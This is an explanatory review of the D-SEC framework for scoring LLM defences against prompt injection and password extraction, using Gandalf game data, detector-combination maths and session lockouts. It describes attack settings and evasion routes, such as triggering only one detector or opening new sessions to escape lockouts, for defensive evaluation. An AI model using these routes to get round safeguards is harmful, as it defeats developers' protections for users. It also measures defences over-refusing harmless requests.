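Security and utility tests often use different tasks and different definitions of failure, so a developer with both results may still not know which defence to choose. Pfister and colleagues presented D-SEC at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 as a single model for both security and utility. In the model, a developer builds an LLM application, M, and adds a defence, d. An attacker tries to exploit the defended application, and a user uses it for legitimate work.

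Attackers and users both interact with the application in sessions. A session is a sequence of transactions by one person, each consisting of a prompt and its response. The person can use what they learn from each response to write the next prompt. Pfister and colleagues concentrate on attackers who type their prompts directly and see only the application's replies, but the model also allows for indirect attacks and for attackers who can see more than the replies.

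Attacker sessions and user sessions come from separate probability distributions, so neither measurement depends on the ratio of attackers to users, whereas overall accuracy does.

Both distributions depend on the application and on the defence. Attackers who face a word filter will write different prompts from attackers who face a warning, so attacks recorded against an old defence may be of little use for evaluating a new one. Legitimate users react too, and may reword a blocked question or give up and leave. A fixed set of prompts cannot capture these reactions.

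### From sessions to a single score

The developer's aim is to maximise the developer utility,

V(d) = (1 − λ) · Q(d) + λ · R(d).

Q(d) is the security of the application with defence d, and R(d) is its utility for legitimate users. Q and R can be any measures that suit the application, provided their units are comparable. The trade-off weight λ ranges from 0, where only security matters, to 1, where only utility matters. Setting λ for a real application is a separate problem.

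For general use, Pfister and colleagues describe every session by two quantities. N is the number of prompts the person sent. B is 1 if the defence blocked the session and 0 if it did not. B means different things for the two groups. An attacker's session counts as blocked only if the defence stopped every attack in it, whereas a user's session counts as blocked if the defence stopped even one request. With P for probability and E for expected value, the three measures are:

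- Attacker failure rate: AFR(d) = P(B = 1), for a random attacker session.
- Session completion rate: SCR(d) = P(B = 0), for a random user session.
- Attacks per exploit: APE(d) = E[N | B = 0], for a random attacker session. This is the average number of attacks that successful attackers needed.

Q is usually the AFR, and R is usually the SCR. Suppose five people attack an application. Three succeed, after 1, 4 and 7 attacks, and two give up, after 3 and 10. The AFR is 2/5 = 0.4 and the APE is (1 + 4 + 7)/3 = 4. If one of four legitimate users has a request blocked, the SCR is 0.75. With λ = 0.5, the developer utility is 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.75 = 0.575.

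The AFR is closely related to the attack success rate (ASR). If every attacker tries exactly once, B is 0 exactly when that one attack succeeds. The probability that B = 0 is then the ASR, so

AFR = 1 − ASR.

When attackers try more than once, an attacker's session fails only if every attack in it fails. The AFR is the probability of such a failure, averaged over all attackers, so it depends on how much they learn from refusals and how much they differ in skill. The SCR equals one minus the false positive rate when each user sends a single request, and it falls as sessions get longer.

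### The Gandalf trial

Pfister and colleagues needed data for the model from attackers who respond to the defence they face. They used Gandalf, an online game in which the player tries to get a secret password from a language model. Lakera, the security company behind both the game and the paper, also sells a product that protects LLM applications. Gandalf has been online since May 2023, and over a million people have played it.

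A player who obtains the password types it into a separate field and moves on to the next level. One player's attempts at one level make up one attacker session. Because no human or LLM has to judge whether an attack worked, the game avoids the judging errors that distort many attack success rates.

From 1 October to 7 November 2024, Lakera ran a randomised version that collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 players. Each player received a random model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and a random setup. In the general setup, the model is an ordinary chatbot. In the summarisation setup, it summarises whatever the player submits, which imitates an indirect attack hidden in a document. In the topic setup, it is a chatbot that should talk only about wizards.

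The game has six levels, and players see a line of text that hints at each defence. In the general setup, the levels are:

- A has no defence. The model knows the password and has no instruction to keep it secret.
- B adds one sentence that tells the model not to reveal the password.
- C1 combines B with a word check. It blocks the exchange if the reply contains the password, or if the player's message contains "password" or "secret".
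- C2 combines B with a checker. The same LLM reads the message and the reply in a separate call and judges whether the player has extracted the password.
- C3 replaces the sentence in B with long instructions, including examples of requests to accept and to reject.
- D combines the word check, the checker and the long instructions.

Players start with A and B, then face the three C levels in random order, and reach D only after beating all three.

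Gandalf has no legitimate users, so Pfister and colleagues used two separate sets of benign prompts to measure utility. BasicUser is a random sample of 1,000 prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. BorderlineUser consists of 60 harmless prompts that they wrote to resemble attacks, such as questions about how ciphers work or how passkeys differ from passwords. They sent every prompt to every level in the general setup.

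A refusal does not count as a false positive if the model had already refused the same prompt at level A, since the defence did not cause it. Nor does it count if the prompt led the model to reveal the password, since a block is then justified. At level A, GPT-3.5 revealed the password in response to 3.9% of benign prompts.

The table shows the results in the general setup for the two stronger models.

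| Level | AFR, GPT-4o-mini | False positives, ordinary | False positives, borderline | AFR, GPT-4 | False positives, ordinary | False positives, borderline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B: short instruction | 0.38 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.20 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| C1: word check | 0.66 | 2.4% | 23.7% | 0.43 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| C2: LLM checker | 0.56 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.39 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| C3: long instructions | 0.88 | 0.1% | 11.9% | 0.93 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
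| D: all combined | 1.00 | 2.2% | 32.2% | 0.78 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The long instructions did better than the word check or the LLM checker, but this doesn't show that instructions are a better type of defence. Pfister and colleagues put more work into the instructions than into the LLM checker. The LLM checker also ran on the same model as the application, so the same attacks tended to work on both.

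According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, this version of GPT-4 shut down on 26 March 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down this version of GPT-4o-mini on 14 January 2027. The individual rates are therefore out of date, but a developer could follow the same procedure with a current model.

### How the choice of users changes the result

At level D, GPT-4o-mini refused 2.2% of the ordinary prompts and 32.2% of the borderline ones. Both tests used the same model and defence, so the whole difference comes from the users' prompts.

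It can be large enough to change which defence is best. The table gives the developer utility of C3 and D for GPT-4o-mini with λ = 0.5, calculated from the rates above.

| Benign prompts | C3 | D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Borderline | 0.88 | 0.84 |

With ordinary prompts, D is a better choice than C3 until λ exceeds about 0.85, but with borderline prompts C3 becomes better once λ exceeds about 0.37. A developer who used a public dataset instead of requests from the application's own users could easily choose the wrong defence.

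The formula also does not rule out blocking everything. That policy has an AFR of 1 and an SCR of 0, so its developer utility is 1 − λ. On ordinary prompts, it scores higher than C3 when λ is below about 0.11.

The borderline rates depend as much on the test set as on the defence. Fourteen of the 60 prompts contain "password" or "secret", and the word check blocks all of them. The GPT-4o-mini results exclude one prompt because the model refused it at level A. Fourteen out of 59 is 23.7%, exactly the false positive rate at C1. If Pfister and colleagues had written seven such prompts instead of fourteen, the rate would have been about half as high. The set is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 32.2% rate at level D is wide, from 20.6% to 45.6%.

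Pfister and colleagues describe their choice of user data as somewhat arbitrary, because they had no actual application in mind, and they do not present either set as typical. They recommend collecting prompts from the application's real users. An IT support bot, for instance, would receive many questions about passwords, so its users' prompts might resemble the borderline set more than the ordinary one.

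### Answers that change without a refusal

SCR reflects only refusals. By that measure, the long instructions at C3 seem to have barely affected GPT-4's ordinary users, since the model refused only 0.2% of their prompts. Pfister and colleagues also compared the defended model's answers to benign prompts with those at level A. They measured the length of each answer relative to the undefended one, and the cosine similarity between the two, which compares numerical representations of the texts and equals 1 when these point in the same direction. The table shows the medians. The GPT-4o results come from a later experiment.

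| Measure and level | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Relative length, B | 0.982 | 0.960 |
| Relative length, C3 | 0.852 | 0.892 |
| Cosine similarity, B | 0.962 | 0.967 |
| Cosine similarity, C3 | 0.933 | 0.953 |

With the long instructions, GPT-4's answers were typically about 15% shorter than without a defence, although the prompts had nothing to do with the password. One sentence of instruction shortened them by only about 2%. A model usually words its answer differently when asked the same question twice, so a similarity slightly below 1 is expected even without a defence. The further drop from B to C3 is better evidence that the instructions changed the content.

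It is less clear whether the answers got worse. Pfister and colleagues take the shorter, altered answers as a sign of lower quality, but some users prefer shorter answers. Asking people or another model to compare the answers, as Chen and colleagues did when testing Meta-SecAlign, would have measured quality more directly. A developer could then use the result as R in place of SCR.

Even counting refusals is hard when the defence is an instruction, so the team searched the replies for stock phrases such as an opening apology. Many of GPT-4o's replies withheld the password without using any of these phrases. A legitimate user could presumably get an equally evasive reply, which the search would count as a completed request.

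### Narrower applications

Pfister and colleagues recommend three strategies for raising developer utility: restricting what the application does, combining several defences, and blocking a session after repeated suspicious prompts. Comparing the three setups provides the evidence for the first strategy. The table shows the average number of levels players solved (upper half) and the AFR at level B (lower half).

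| | General chatbot | Summariser | Wizard chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Levels solved, GPT-3.5 | 1.95 | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| Levels solved, GPT-4o-mini | 1.50 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Levels solved, GPT-4 | 1.73 | 1.28 | 1.37 |
| AFR at B, GPT-3.5 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| AFR at B, GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| AFR at B, GPT-4 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Players solved fewer levels in the narrower applications with all three models. Level B gives the cleanest comparison between setups because 86% to 89% of players beat level A in each setup, so the groups that reached B were similar. At level B, players failed much more often against the narrower applications.

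At later levels, the wizard chatbot sometimes had a lower AFR than the general one, but this does not prove that its defence was weaker. With GPT-4o-mini, for instance, its AFR at C3 was 0.63, compared with 0.88 in the general setup. Nearly three-quarters of the players who attacked the GPT-4o-mini wizard chatbot had already been eliminated at level B, so those who went on were probably better attackers.

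The general chatbot and the summariser also differ in their instructions, not only in the breadth of their tasks. At level B, the chatbot has an instruction not to reveal the password, while the summariser has an instruction to write a one-sentence summary and three examples of how to respond. The results therefore compare particular pairs of task and instruction, and part of the advantage may come from the examples.

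Different kinds of attack also worked better in different setups. After adjusting for the model and the level, Pfister and colleagues estimate that one common category of attack succeeded about 50% of the time against the summariser but only about 20% against the general chatbot. A fixed list of attacks collected from one application could therefore give a misleading ranking in another.

The main gap is in measuring utility. The team sent benign prompts only to the general chatbot, so the other two setups have no SCR and their developer utility can't be calculated. The ordinary prompts would not have suited those setups anyway, since a wizard chatbot is supposed to refuse most of them. A fair test would need people who want to talk about wizards or have documents to summarise.

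Such people would probably have noticed the defences. At C1, the wizard chatbot blocks every message that does not contain the word "wizard", even a follow-up question about Merlin. The summariser's word check blocks any document that contains "summarize". At C3, one of the examples that teach the wizard chatbot how to behave shows it refusing to compare wizards with scientists, a request that a fan might reasonably consider on topic. Pfister and colleagues do advise developers to check that a restriction does not reduce utility.

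When the developer never intended the extra uses, restricting an application may still be one of the defences that harm usability least. A customer-service bot loses nothing of value if it stops writing poems. But when the boundary of the task is hard to describe, the model will also refuse some of the requests it is meant to answer.

### Attackers who give up

A Gandalf session ends when the player enters the password or stops playing. Someone who gets bored after three prompts therefore counts as a failed attacker, just like someone who tries for a whole afternoon. Players could also switch to the ordinary version of the game at any time. Even when the site showed the trial to every visitor, only about 30% of all prompts went to it. Some of the recorded failures may be people who preferred the ordinary version.

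The AFR thus depends on attackers' patience as well as on the defence, and patience varies widely. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a platform for security challenges. The median user made 18 attempts, the average was 128, and the most active user made 37,698. About 2% of all attempts succeeded.

Suppose every attempt has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. The table shows the AFR and the attacks per exploit if all attackers give up after 18 failed attempts, after 128, or never.

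| Attackers give up after | AFR | Attacks per exploit |
|---|---:|---:|
| 18 attempts | 0.70 | 9 |
| 128 attempts | 0.08 | 40 |
| Never | 0.00 | 50 |

The defence is equally strong in every row. When attackers are impatient, the AFR makes it look much better, while attacks per exploit make it look worse because the average includes only the quick successes.

In the Gandalf trial, players sent an average of 18 prompts each across all the levels they reached. Randomisation makes their patience similar across models and setups, at least at the first levels, so the AFR can still help rank defences there. But the AFR is a poor estimate of how often a criminal with money at stake would fail. A developer should report it with the number of attempts allowed, or with a curve showing the share of attackers still unsuccessful after each attempt.

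Pfister and colleagues describe their estimate of attacks per exploit as the total number of attacks divided by the number of exploits, but their formula counts only the attacks of successful attackers. In the example of five attackers, the formula gives 12/3 = 4, while dividing all the attacks by the number of exploits gives 25/3, or about 8. The second figure is closer to the number of attacks a whole group of attackers needs to obtain one exploit.

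The measure becomes unstable when almost no attackers succeed. For GPT-4o-mini at level D in the summarisation setup, the AFR was 0.83, yet the measure was 2.0, which on its own would suggest an easy level. In the general setup, no attacker succeeded, so the measure was undefined.

### Who reaches the last level

Level D contains all the instructions of C3 and adds two checks, so it should be at least as hard for any given attacker. Yet for GPT-4 in the general setup, the AFR was 0.93 at C3 and 0.78 at D. The AFR was lower at D than at C3 in six of the nine combinations of model and setup.

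The AFR is probably lower for D than for C3 largely because different people played the two levels. Only players who had beaten all the earlier levels reached D. Suppose 100 skilled and 900 casual players try C3, and 60 of the skilled players and 9 of the casual ones beat it. The AFR is 1 − 69/1,000 = 0.93. These 69 players go on to D, where 15 of the skilled players and none of the casual ones succeed, so the AFR is 1 − 15/69 = 0.78. Both groups find D harder than C3, and the success rate of skilled players falls from 60% to 25%. The AFR still goes down because few casual players reach D.

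These numbers are invented to fit the two rates, but they show that selection alone could produce the reversal. Players who reached D had also practised on five earlier levels. GPT-3.5 shows a similar pattern earlier in the game, where its AFR in the general setup fell from 0.21 at B to 0.15 at C2, even though C2 is B with an added checker.

A software error may also have contributed. Until 21 October, the long instructions in the general setup contained a wrong password next to the right one, so some players could have failed by extracting the wrong one. Pfister and colleagues believe that the error had no significant effect.

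The C levels are easier to compare with each other because players met them in random order. The comparison is still imperfect, since players saw a second C level only after beating the first. In the general setup, C3 was the hardest of the three, so more of its players had already beaten another C level. The results therefore, if anything, understate how much harder C3 was than C1 and C2. Sending some players straight from B to D would have made D comparable as well.

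The published figures for level D also disagree. The main text reports that, of the players who reached D, 2.9% beat it in the general setup, 6.3% in the summarisation setup and 6.4% in the topic setup. But GPT-4's AFR of 0.78 means 22% of its attackers beat the level. The 2.9% appears to be the share of all players who beat D, 0.7%, divided by the 24.4% who supposedly beat all three C levels. But at most 18% of attackers beat C3, whichever model they faced, so 24.4% cannot have beaten all three. That figure is more likely the share who beat at least one. If so, far fewer players reached D than the calculation assumes, and the 2.9% is too low. The AFRs are the better guide, although they are based on few players.

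### Severity and shared attacks

The AFR treats every exploit as equally serious. That is reasonable in Gandalf, where there is only one thing to steal, but an attack on an email assistant might reveal its instructions or send a forged message to every employee. Pfister and colleagues suggest weighting attacks by severity and likelihood. One could, for instance, define security as 1 − E[s], where s is the severity of an attacker session, from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst possible harm). If 10% of attackers succeed against each of two defences, both have an AFR of 0.9. But if successful attacks have a severity of 0.1 against the first defence and 1 against the second, their security is 0.99 and 0.9 respectively.

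Several of the same researchers later worked with the UK AI Security Institute on a test with more varied goals, described in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025). The test has ten agent scenarios, including a coding assistant, a travel planner and a legal assistant. Instead of counting each attack as a success or a failure, it scores the attack from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's output matches what the attacker wanted. The score doesn't measure how much damage the attack would do.

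Players in a new version of Gandalf wrote 194,331 different attacks for these scenarios. Bazinska and colleagues selected the 210 strongest and ran them against 34 models. Extended reasoning made most models more secure, but larger models were not consistently more secure than smaller ones. The strongest attacks scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.18 for the attacks the team released publicly, so a security score depends heavily on which attackers an evaluator samples.

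This benchmark is less dynamic than D-SEC because its attacks, which people wrote in response to feedback, were fixed before they were tested on the 34 models. Bazinska and colleagues did not measure how well the models did their intended tasks in the ten scenarios, and they refer developers to D-SEC for weighing security against utility.

D-SEC also assumes that attacker sessions are independent. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies a similar game, Tensor Trust, in which this is clearly false. Players write instructions to protect their own virtual bank accounts and attack other players' accounts. Each player can read every attack on their own account and see whether it worked. The data contain 563,349 attack records.

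Players copied attacks that had beaten them. They took 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence and used them against somebody else within a week. They did the same with 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. Among successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had previously received from another player.

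Tensor Trust shows players the attacks against them. Most applications do not, so copying may be less common elsewhere, but attackers can still share successful prompts online. If they do, a week of testing with 1,000 attackers provides less information than 1,000 independent sessions would, and the AFR can fall suddenly when one good attack spreads, which an average over past sessions does not predict.

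Defenders learn between sessions as well. Chen and colleagues found that after players changed a broken defence, similar attacks succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often against them, relative to other defenders. D-SEC allows a defence to react to earlier prompts in the same session, but each set of measurements describes one defence. A repair produces a new defence with two new distributions, which the developer has to measure.

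### Limits that the D-SEC paper states

Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that extracting a password is a narrow task and that their results need confirmation in other applications. They also consider it hard to compare types of defence fairly, because there is no obvious way to make a filter and an instruction equally strict. Their defences that react to earlier prompts only count suspicious messages and then block the session. They call for subtler defences of this kind, especially for agents, and for utility measures that go beyond blocking. The fidelity scores of Hermon and colleagues are a later example of such a measure, and a developer could use one as R.

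Collecting the data may be the largest practical obstacle. Pfister and colleagues expect that most developers can easily gather representative prompts from their users. Attackers who adapt to the defence are much harder to find. Lakera's popular game attracted thousands of them, but a company with an ordinary chatbot would have to pay testers or use automated attacks. When the paper appeared, Pfister and colleagues thought that automated attacks could not yet match human players in diversity and accuracy.

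## Combining detectors that only block or allow

Developers often protect an application with several detectors, such as a word filter and an LLM that looks for attacks. They can use D-SEC to score such a combination as they would any other defence. The calculation is simplest when every detector checks the same transaction and only votes to block or allow it.

With K detectors, let yᵢ be 1 if detector i votes to block and 0 if it votes to allow. The votes on a transaction form a pattern y = (y₁, …, y_K). An aggregation function f maps each pattern to 1 (block) or 0 (allow). The "any" rule blocks if at least one detector votes to block, and the "all" rule blocks only if every detector does. Majority voting is in between. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of attack detectors for web agents, includes both the "any" rule and majority voting. Majority voting has a lower risk of false positives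 than the "any" rule but also catches fewer attacks.

### Why separate block rates are not enough

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, but if they miss entirely different ones, none do. A developer therefore cannot determine how well the detectors work together from their separate miss rates alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses on the same input, then

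P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if ρ = 0.

Whether that holds depends on the detectors. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested detectors on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and an LLM judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, and in the test both missed 1.3%. Two LLM judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses. Adding the second judge still halved the number of missed actions, but an independent judge would have cut it by nearly 90%.

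Yang also expresses the result as a number of independent layers,

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g,

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The rules and the judge are worth about 2.1 layers, and the two judges about 1.3. LLM judges may share weaknesses, or some harmful actions may be hard for any detector to recognise. Depending on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss, it explained between 32% and 62% of the correlation between judges.

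A detector's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to a combination. When Yang added rules about cloud services to the original set, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a referral to a human as a miss. Yet the new rules caught nothing that a group of three LLM judges had missed. What a detector adds also depends on how referrals are counted. If a referral counts as a miss, adding the original rules caught 86 more actions, summed over four groups of three judges, and adding a fourth judge caught 22. If it counts as a catch, the totals are 31 and 21. None of these tests involved an attacker who adapted to the detectors.

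The "any" rule blocks fewer legitimate requests when the detectors' false positives overlap. Two detectors with false positive rates of 5% together block 5% of legitimate requests if they wrongly flag the same ones, and 10% if they always flag different ones. The ideal pair would wrongly block the same requests but miss different attacks.

To measure overlap between detectors, an evaluator has to give them all the same prompts. Researchers often write separate attacks against each defence and compare which harmful goals they achieve. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this comparison does not show whether a single prompt would get past both defences. They measured how closely the goals achieved against one safeguard correlated with those achieved against another, using seven safeguards. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 when the one strong safeguard was excluded, but two runs of the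 same attack on a model with no safeguards also had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the apparent overlap arose because some harmful goals are easier to achieve than others.

### How much Gandalf's defences overlap

Players in the Gandalf trial sent each attack to only one level, so the original data don't show how different defences would handle the same attack. Pfister and colleagues therefore took the last prompt from each session at the three C levels, which use a word check, an LLM checker and long instructions. They left out the summarisation setup and any prompt that level B's short instruction stopped, then sent the rest to all three defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks were blocked by all three. Pfister and colleagues conclude that the defences catch different attacks and that combining them can improve security.

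The conclusion is reasonable, but the Gandalf results are about what one would expect from three mediocre detectors with roughly independent errors. If three independent detectors each blocked half of all attacks, 12.5% of attacks would be blocked by all three and 87.5% by at least one. The corresponding figures in Gandalf were 14.5% and 87%.

The choice of prompts probably also reduced the overlap. If a player had beaten a level, their last prompt there had got past one of the three defences, so all three could block it only if the model responded differently the second time.

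### The developer utility of any rule

Let a(y) be the share of attacks that produce the vote pattern y, and u(y) the share of legitimate requests that do. If each session consists of one transaction, security is the share of attacks that the rule blocks and utility is the share of legitimate requests that it allows. The developer utility of any rule f is therefore

V(f) = (1 − λ) · Σ a(y) · f(y) + λ · Σ u(y) · (1 − f(y)),

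where both sums run over all 2ᴷ patterns.

Pfister and colleagues state this result as Proposition E.1, but the printed formula appears to swap the two conditions. It counts attacks when f(y) = 0 and legitimate requests when f(y) = 1, so a developer would score higher by letting attacks through and blocking legitimate requests. The formula above follows the paper's definitions of AFR and SCR. The error seems to be only in the printed formula, because the published results correctly show that blocking everything is the best policy when only security matters.

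The table gives the security and utility of the "any" and "all" rules for Gandalf's three C-level defences, with utility measured on the borderline prompts. The last three columns give the developer utility calculated from these rounded figures, with the two extreme policies for comparison.

| Rule | Security | Utility | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Block everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
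| Block if any defence fires | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Block only if all fire | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Block nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The "any" rule beats the "all" rule until λ reaches about 0.66. At λ = 0.75, the "any" rule does worse than no defence because it blocks 38% of the borderline requests. With ordinary prompts, it would block far fewer and would remain a good choice at much higher λ.

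Pfister and colleagues also searched all possible rules for the best one. At λ = 0.25 it was the "any" rule. At λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75 it lay between "any" and "all", blocking some patterns of votes but not others. The gain over "any" can be small. In another version of the results, where the "any" and "all" rules have slightly lower security (0.84 and 0.10), the best rule at λ = 0.5 scored 0.76, compared with 0.73 for "any".

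These calculations assume that no defence changes the text that the others check. The long instructions break this assumption because they change the reply that the word check and the LLM checker examine. The error can be large when a stack contains such defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured their seven safeguards separately and estimated that together they would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

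### Finding the best rule

A rule for combining K detectors has to give a decision for each of the 2ᴷ patterns of block and allow, so there are 2^(2ᴷ) possible rules. That is 16 rules for two detectors, 256 for three, 65,536 for four and about 4.3 billion for five. Pfister and colleagues could try every rule for three defences, but six would give about 18 billion billion rules.

Fortunately, a developer doesn't need to try them all. The formula for V(f) can be rearranged as

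V(f) = λ + Σ f(y) · [(1 − λ) · a(y) − λ · u(y)].

Each pattern contributes separately, so the best rule blocks a pattern exactly when its term in square brackets is positive. For patterns that occur among legitimate requests, this means

a(y) / u(y) > λ / (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.5, for instance, the best rule blocks every pattern of detector outputs that is more common among attacks than among legitimate requests. For five detectors, finding this rule takes 32 comparisons, one per pattern, instead of testing all 4.3 billion possible rules.

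In the Gandalf results, about 13% of attacks and 62% of borderline requests trigger no defence, a ratio of about 0.21. Once λ falls below about 0.17, the best rule blocks even the transactions that trigger no defence, and so blocks everything. This follows from the weights, and a developer who finds it absurd has probably set λ too low.

Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar use the same method in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (2007), sorting the patterns by this ratio and blocking those with the highest values. They prove that no other rule based on the votes catches more attacks at the same false positive rate. If the detectors are independent and each does better than chance, the "any" and "all" rules are always optimal, each for some range of λ. If the detectors are not independent, it may be that neither rule is optimal for any λ.

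One of their examples shows how this can happen. Detector A catches 70% of attacks and wrongly blocks 20% of legitimate requests. Detector B catches 42.5% and wrongly blocks 40%.

| Detectors that fire | Attacks, a(y) | Legitimate requests, u(y) | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 20% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Only B | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Only A | 37.5% | 10% | 3.75 |
| Both | 32.5% | 10% | 3.25 |

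At λ = 0.5, the best rule is to follow A and ignore B. Its developer utility is 0.75, compared with 0.65 for "any" and 0.61 for "all". B does slightly better than chance by itself, but adds nothing useful to A's vote.

The example also shows that attackers may be able to exploit an optimised rule. When λ is between 0.25 and about 0.29, the best rule blocks everything except requests that trigger only B. An attacker who discovered this could get through by deliberately triggering only B. A developer can prevent this by considering only rules in which an extra vote to block never changes the decision from block to allow. For three detectors, 20 of the 256 rules meet this condition.

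Estimating a(y) and u(y) becomes harder as detectors are added. Ten detectors can produce 1,024 patterns, and many will be rare or absent in the test data. Barreno and colleagues discuss this problem and had to treat patterns with zero counts as a special case. Even with three detectors, each of Gandalf's 60 borderline prompts changes the measured utility by about 1.7 percentage points. A developer should choose the rule on one set of prompts and score it on another, because a rule fitted to a small sample will perform better on that sample than on new prompts.

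The shares also change when attackers change their methods. In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a filter that looks for statistically odd text blocked every prompt with a particular machine-generated ending but none of the attacks written in fluent sentences. A rule fitted to statistically odd prompts would give a lot of weight to this filter's vote, and attackers could respond by writing fluently.

### Blocking a session after repeated flags

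Besides judging each transaction alone, a defence can count the prompts it flags as suspicious in a session and end the session when the count reaches a threshold T. This limits how often an attacker can fail. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of success and the defence flags every failure. An attacker with 100 tries succeeds 63% of the time, but one who is locked out after three failures succeeds only 3% of the time.

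Legitimate users may be locked out too. If the defence wrongly flags each prompt with probability p, independently of the others, the number of flags in a session of L prompts has a binomial distribution. The user avoids being locked out if there are fewer than T flags, which has probability

SCR(T) = Σ C(L, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, T − 1,

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of L. Pfister and colleagues average this over sessions of different lengths. Their benign data contain only single prompts, so they assume that users' sessions are as long as attackers' sessions.

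The two false positive rates of GPT-4o-mini at level D show how sensitive the result is. They were 32.2% for borderline prompts and 2.2% for ordinary ones. For a session of 10 borderline prompts with T = 3, the probabilities of zero, one and two flags are

0.678¹⁰ + 10 · 0.322 · 0.678⁹ + 45 · 0.322² · 0.678⁸ ≈ 0.021 + 0.098 + 0.208 ≈ 0.33.

About a third of these users keep their sessions, compared with 99.9% when the prompts are ordinary. Longer sessions carry more risk even for ordinary users, and only about 90% of them keep their sessions over 50 prompts.

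This SCR differs from the earlier one, which counted a session as complete only if the defence blocked none of its requests. Under the new formula, a session can count as complete even if the defence blocks two of its requests.

| False positive rate per prompt | No request blocked in 10 | Not locked out, T = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.2% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 32.2% | 2% | 33% |

Adding a lockout to a defence that already blocks each flagged prompt can only make things worse for borderline users. If a developer compared the two columns directly, however, the lockout would seem to raise utility for these users from 2% to 33%. A fair comparison would use the same measure for both defences, such as the share of all requests that are answered.

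The assumption of independent flags is also unrealistic, because a person who asks one question about passwords is likely to ask another. If the defence averaged 2.2% by flagging every prompt from 2.2% of users and none from anyone else, it would lock out those users, about 19 times as many as the formula predicts. At a rate of 32.2%, the same kind of clustering would instead raise the share of users who keep their sessions from 33% to 68%. Developers can avoid the assumption by replaying whole sessions from real users.

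To measure the effect on attackers, Pfister and colleagues took successful Gandalf sessions in which the final prompt got past all three C-level defences. They ran every prompt from these sessions through the defences and counted the flags. With the combined defence and T = 3, a lockout would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because the players had already triggered the defences while searching for a prompt that worked. Lower thresholds stop more attackers but also lock out more users. Pfister and colleagues found the highest developer utility at T = 2 when λ = 0.4.

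The 75% comes from replaying sessions in which players faced no lockout. Attackers who knew about the lockout might test their prompts elsewhere or start a new session after two flags. With a 1% chance of success per attack, 30 new sessions of three tries each would bring the attacker's overall success rate back to about 60%. Session blocking therefore works best when new accounts are hard to get, and it does not stop someone who starts with a prompt that already works.

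## Combining defences that change what the model sees

Every detector checks the same transaction, so a developer can use the detectors' votes to predict how a group of them will perform. Many defences instead change something the rest of the application depends on. They may rewrite a document, take tools away from an agent or retrain the model.

Suppose a defence paraphrases each document x as T(x), and a filter then checks the paraphrase and returns a decision g(T(x)). Testing the paraphraser and the filter separately misses two effects. A separate test of the filter measures g(x), but the combined defence depends on g(T(x)). The model also receives T(x) instead of x, so the user's task may fail even if the filter allows everything.

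Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack of seven safeguards refused far more harmless prompts than separate tests had suggested. Out of 100 prompts, it refused 23 that no safeguard refused by itself. Two of the safeguards alter how the model responds, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. One adds instructions that encourage refusals, and the other sends the model several copies of the prompt with some characters changed and takes a majority vote. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack answered only 2.

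Security was also worse than predicted. Without the strongest safeguard, attacks on the stack succeeded for 57% of harmful goals. The prediction, based on separate attacks on the six remaining safeguards, was 47%. This is weaker evidence of interference, because an attack that works in one run often fails in the next, which lowers the prediction. The gap was similar for two filters that leave the text unchanged and blocked almost none of these attacks, with 65% predicted and 72% measured.

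Stacking defences does not always cause problems. When Bhowmik combined four memory defences, the agent's accuracy in every conversation matched its accuracy with the screening defence alone. The stack blocked only 3 of 750 turns per run, so the defences had few chances to interfere with each other. An early version failed completely because wrapping the defences around each other cut the reranker off from the memory store, but the software crashed, so the error was easy to notice. In *Landseer*, a framework for testing combinations of machine-learning defences, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) separate such failures from losses of performance. They call defences structurally composable if they can run together and produce an output, and qualitatively composable if they can do so without significantly harming performance.

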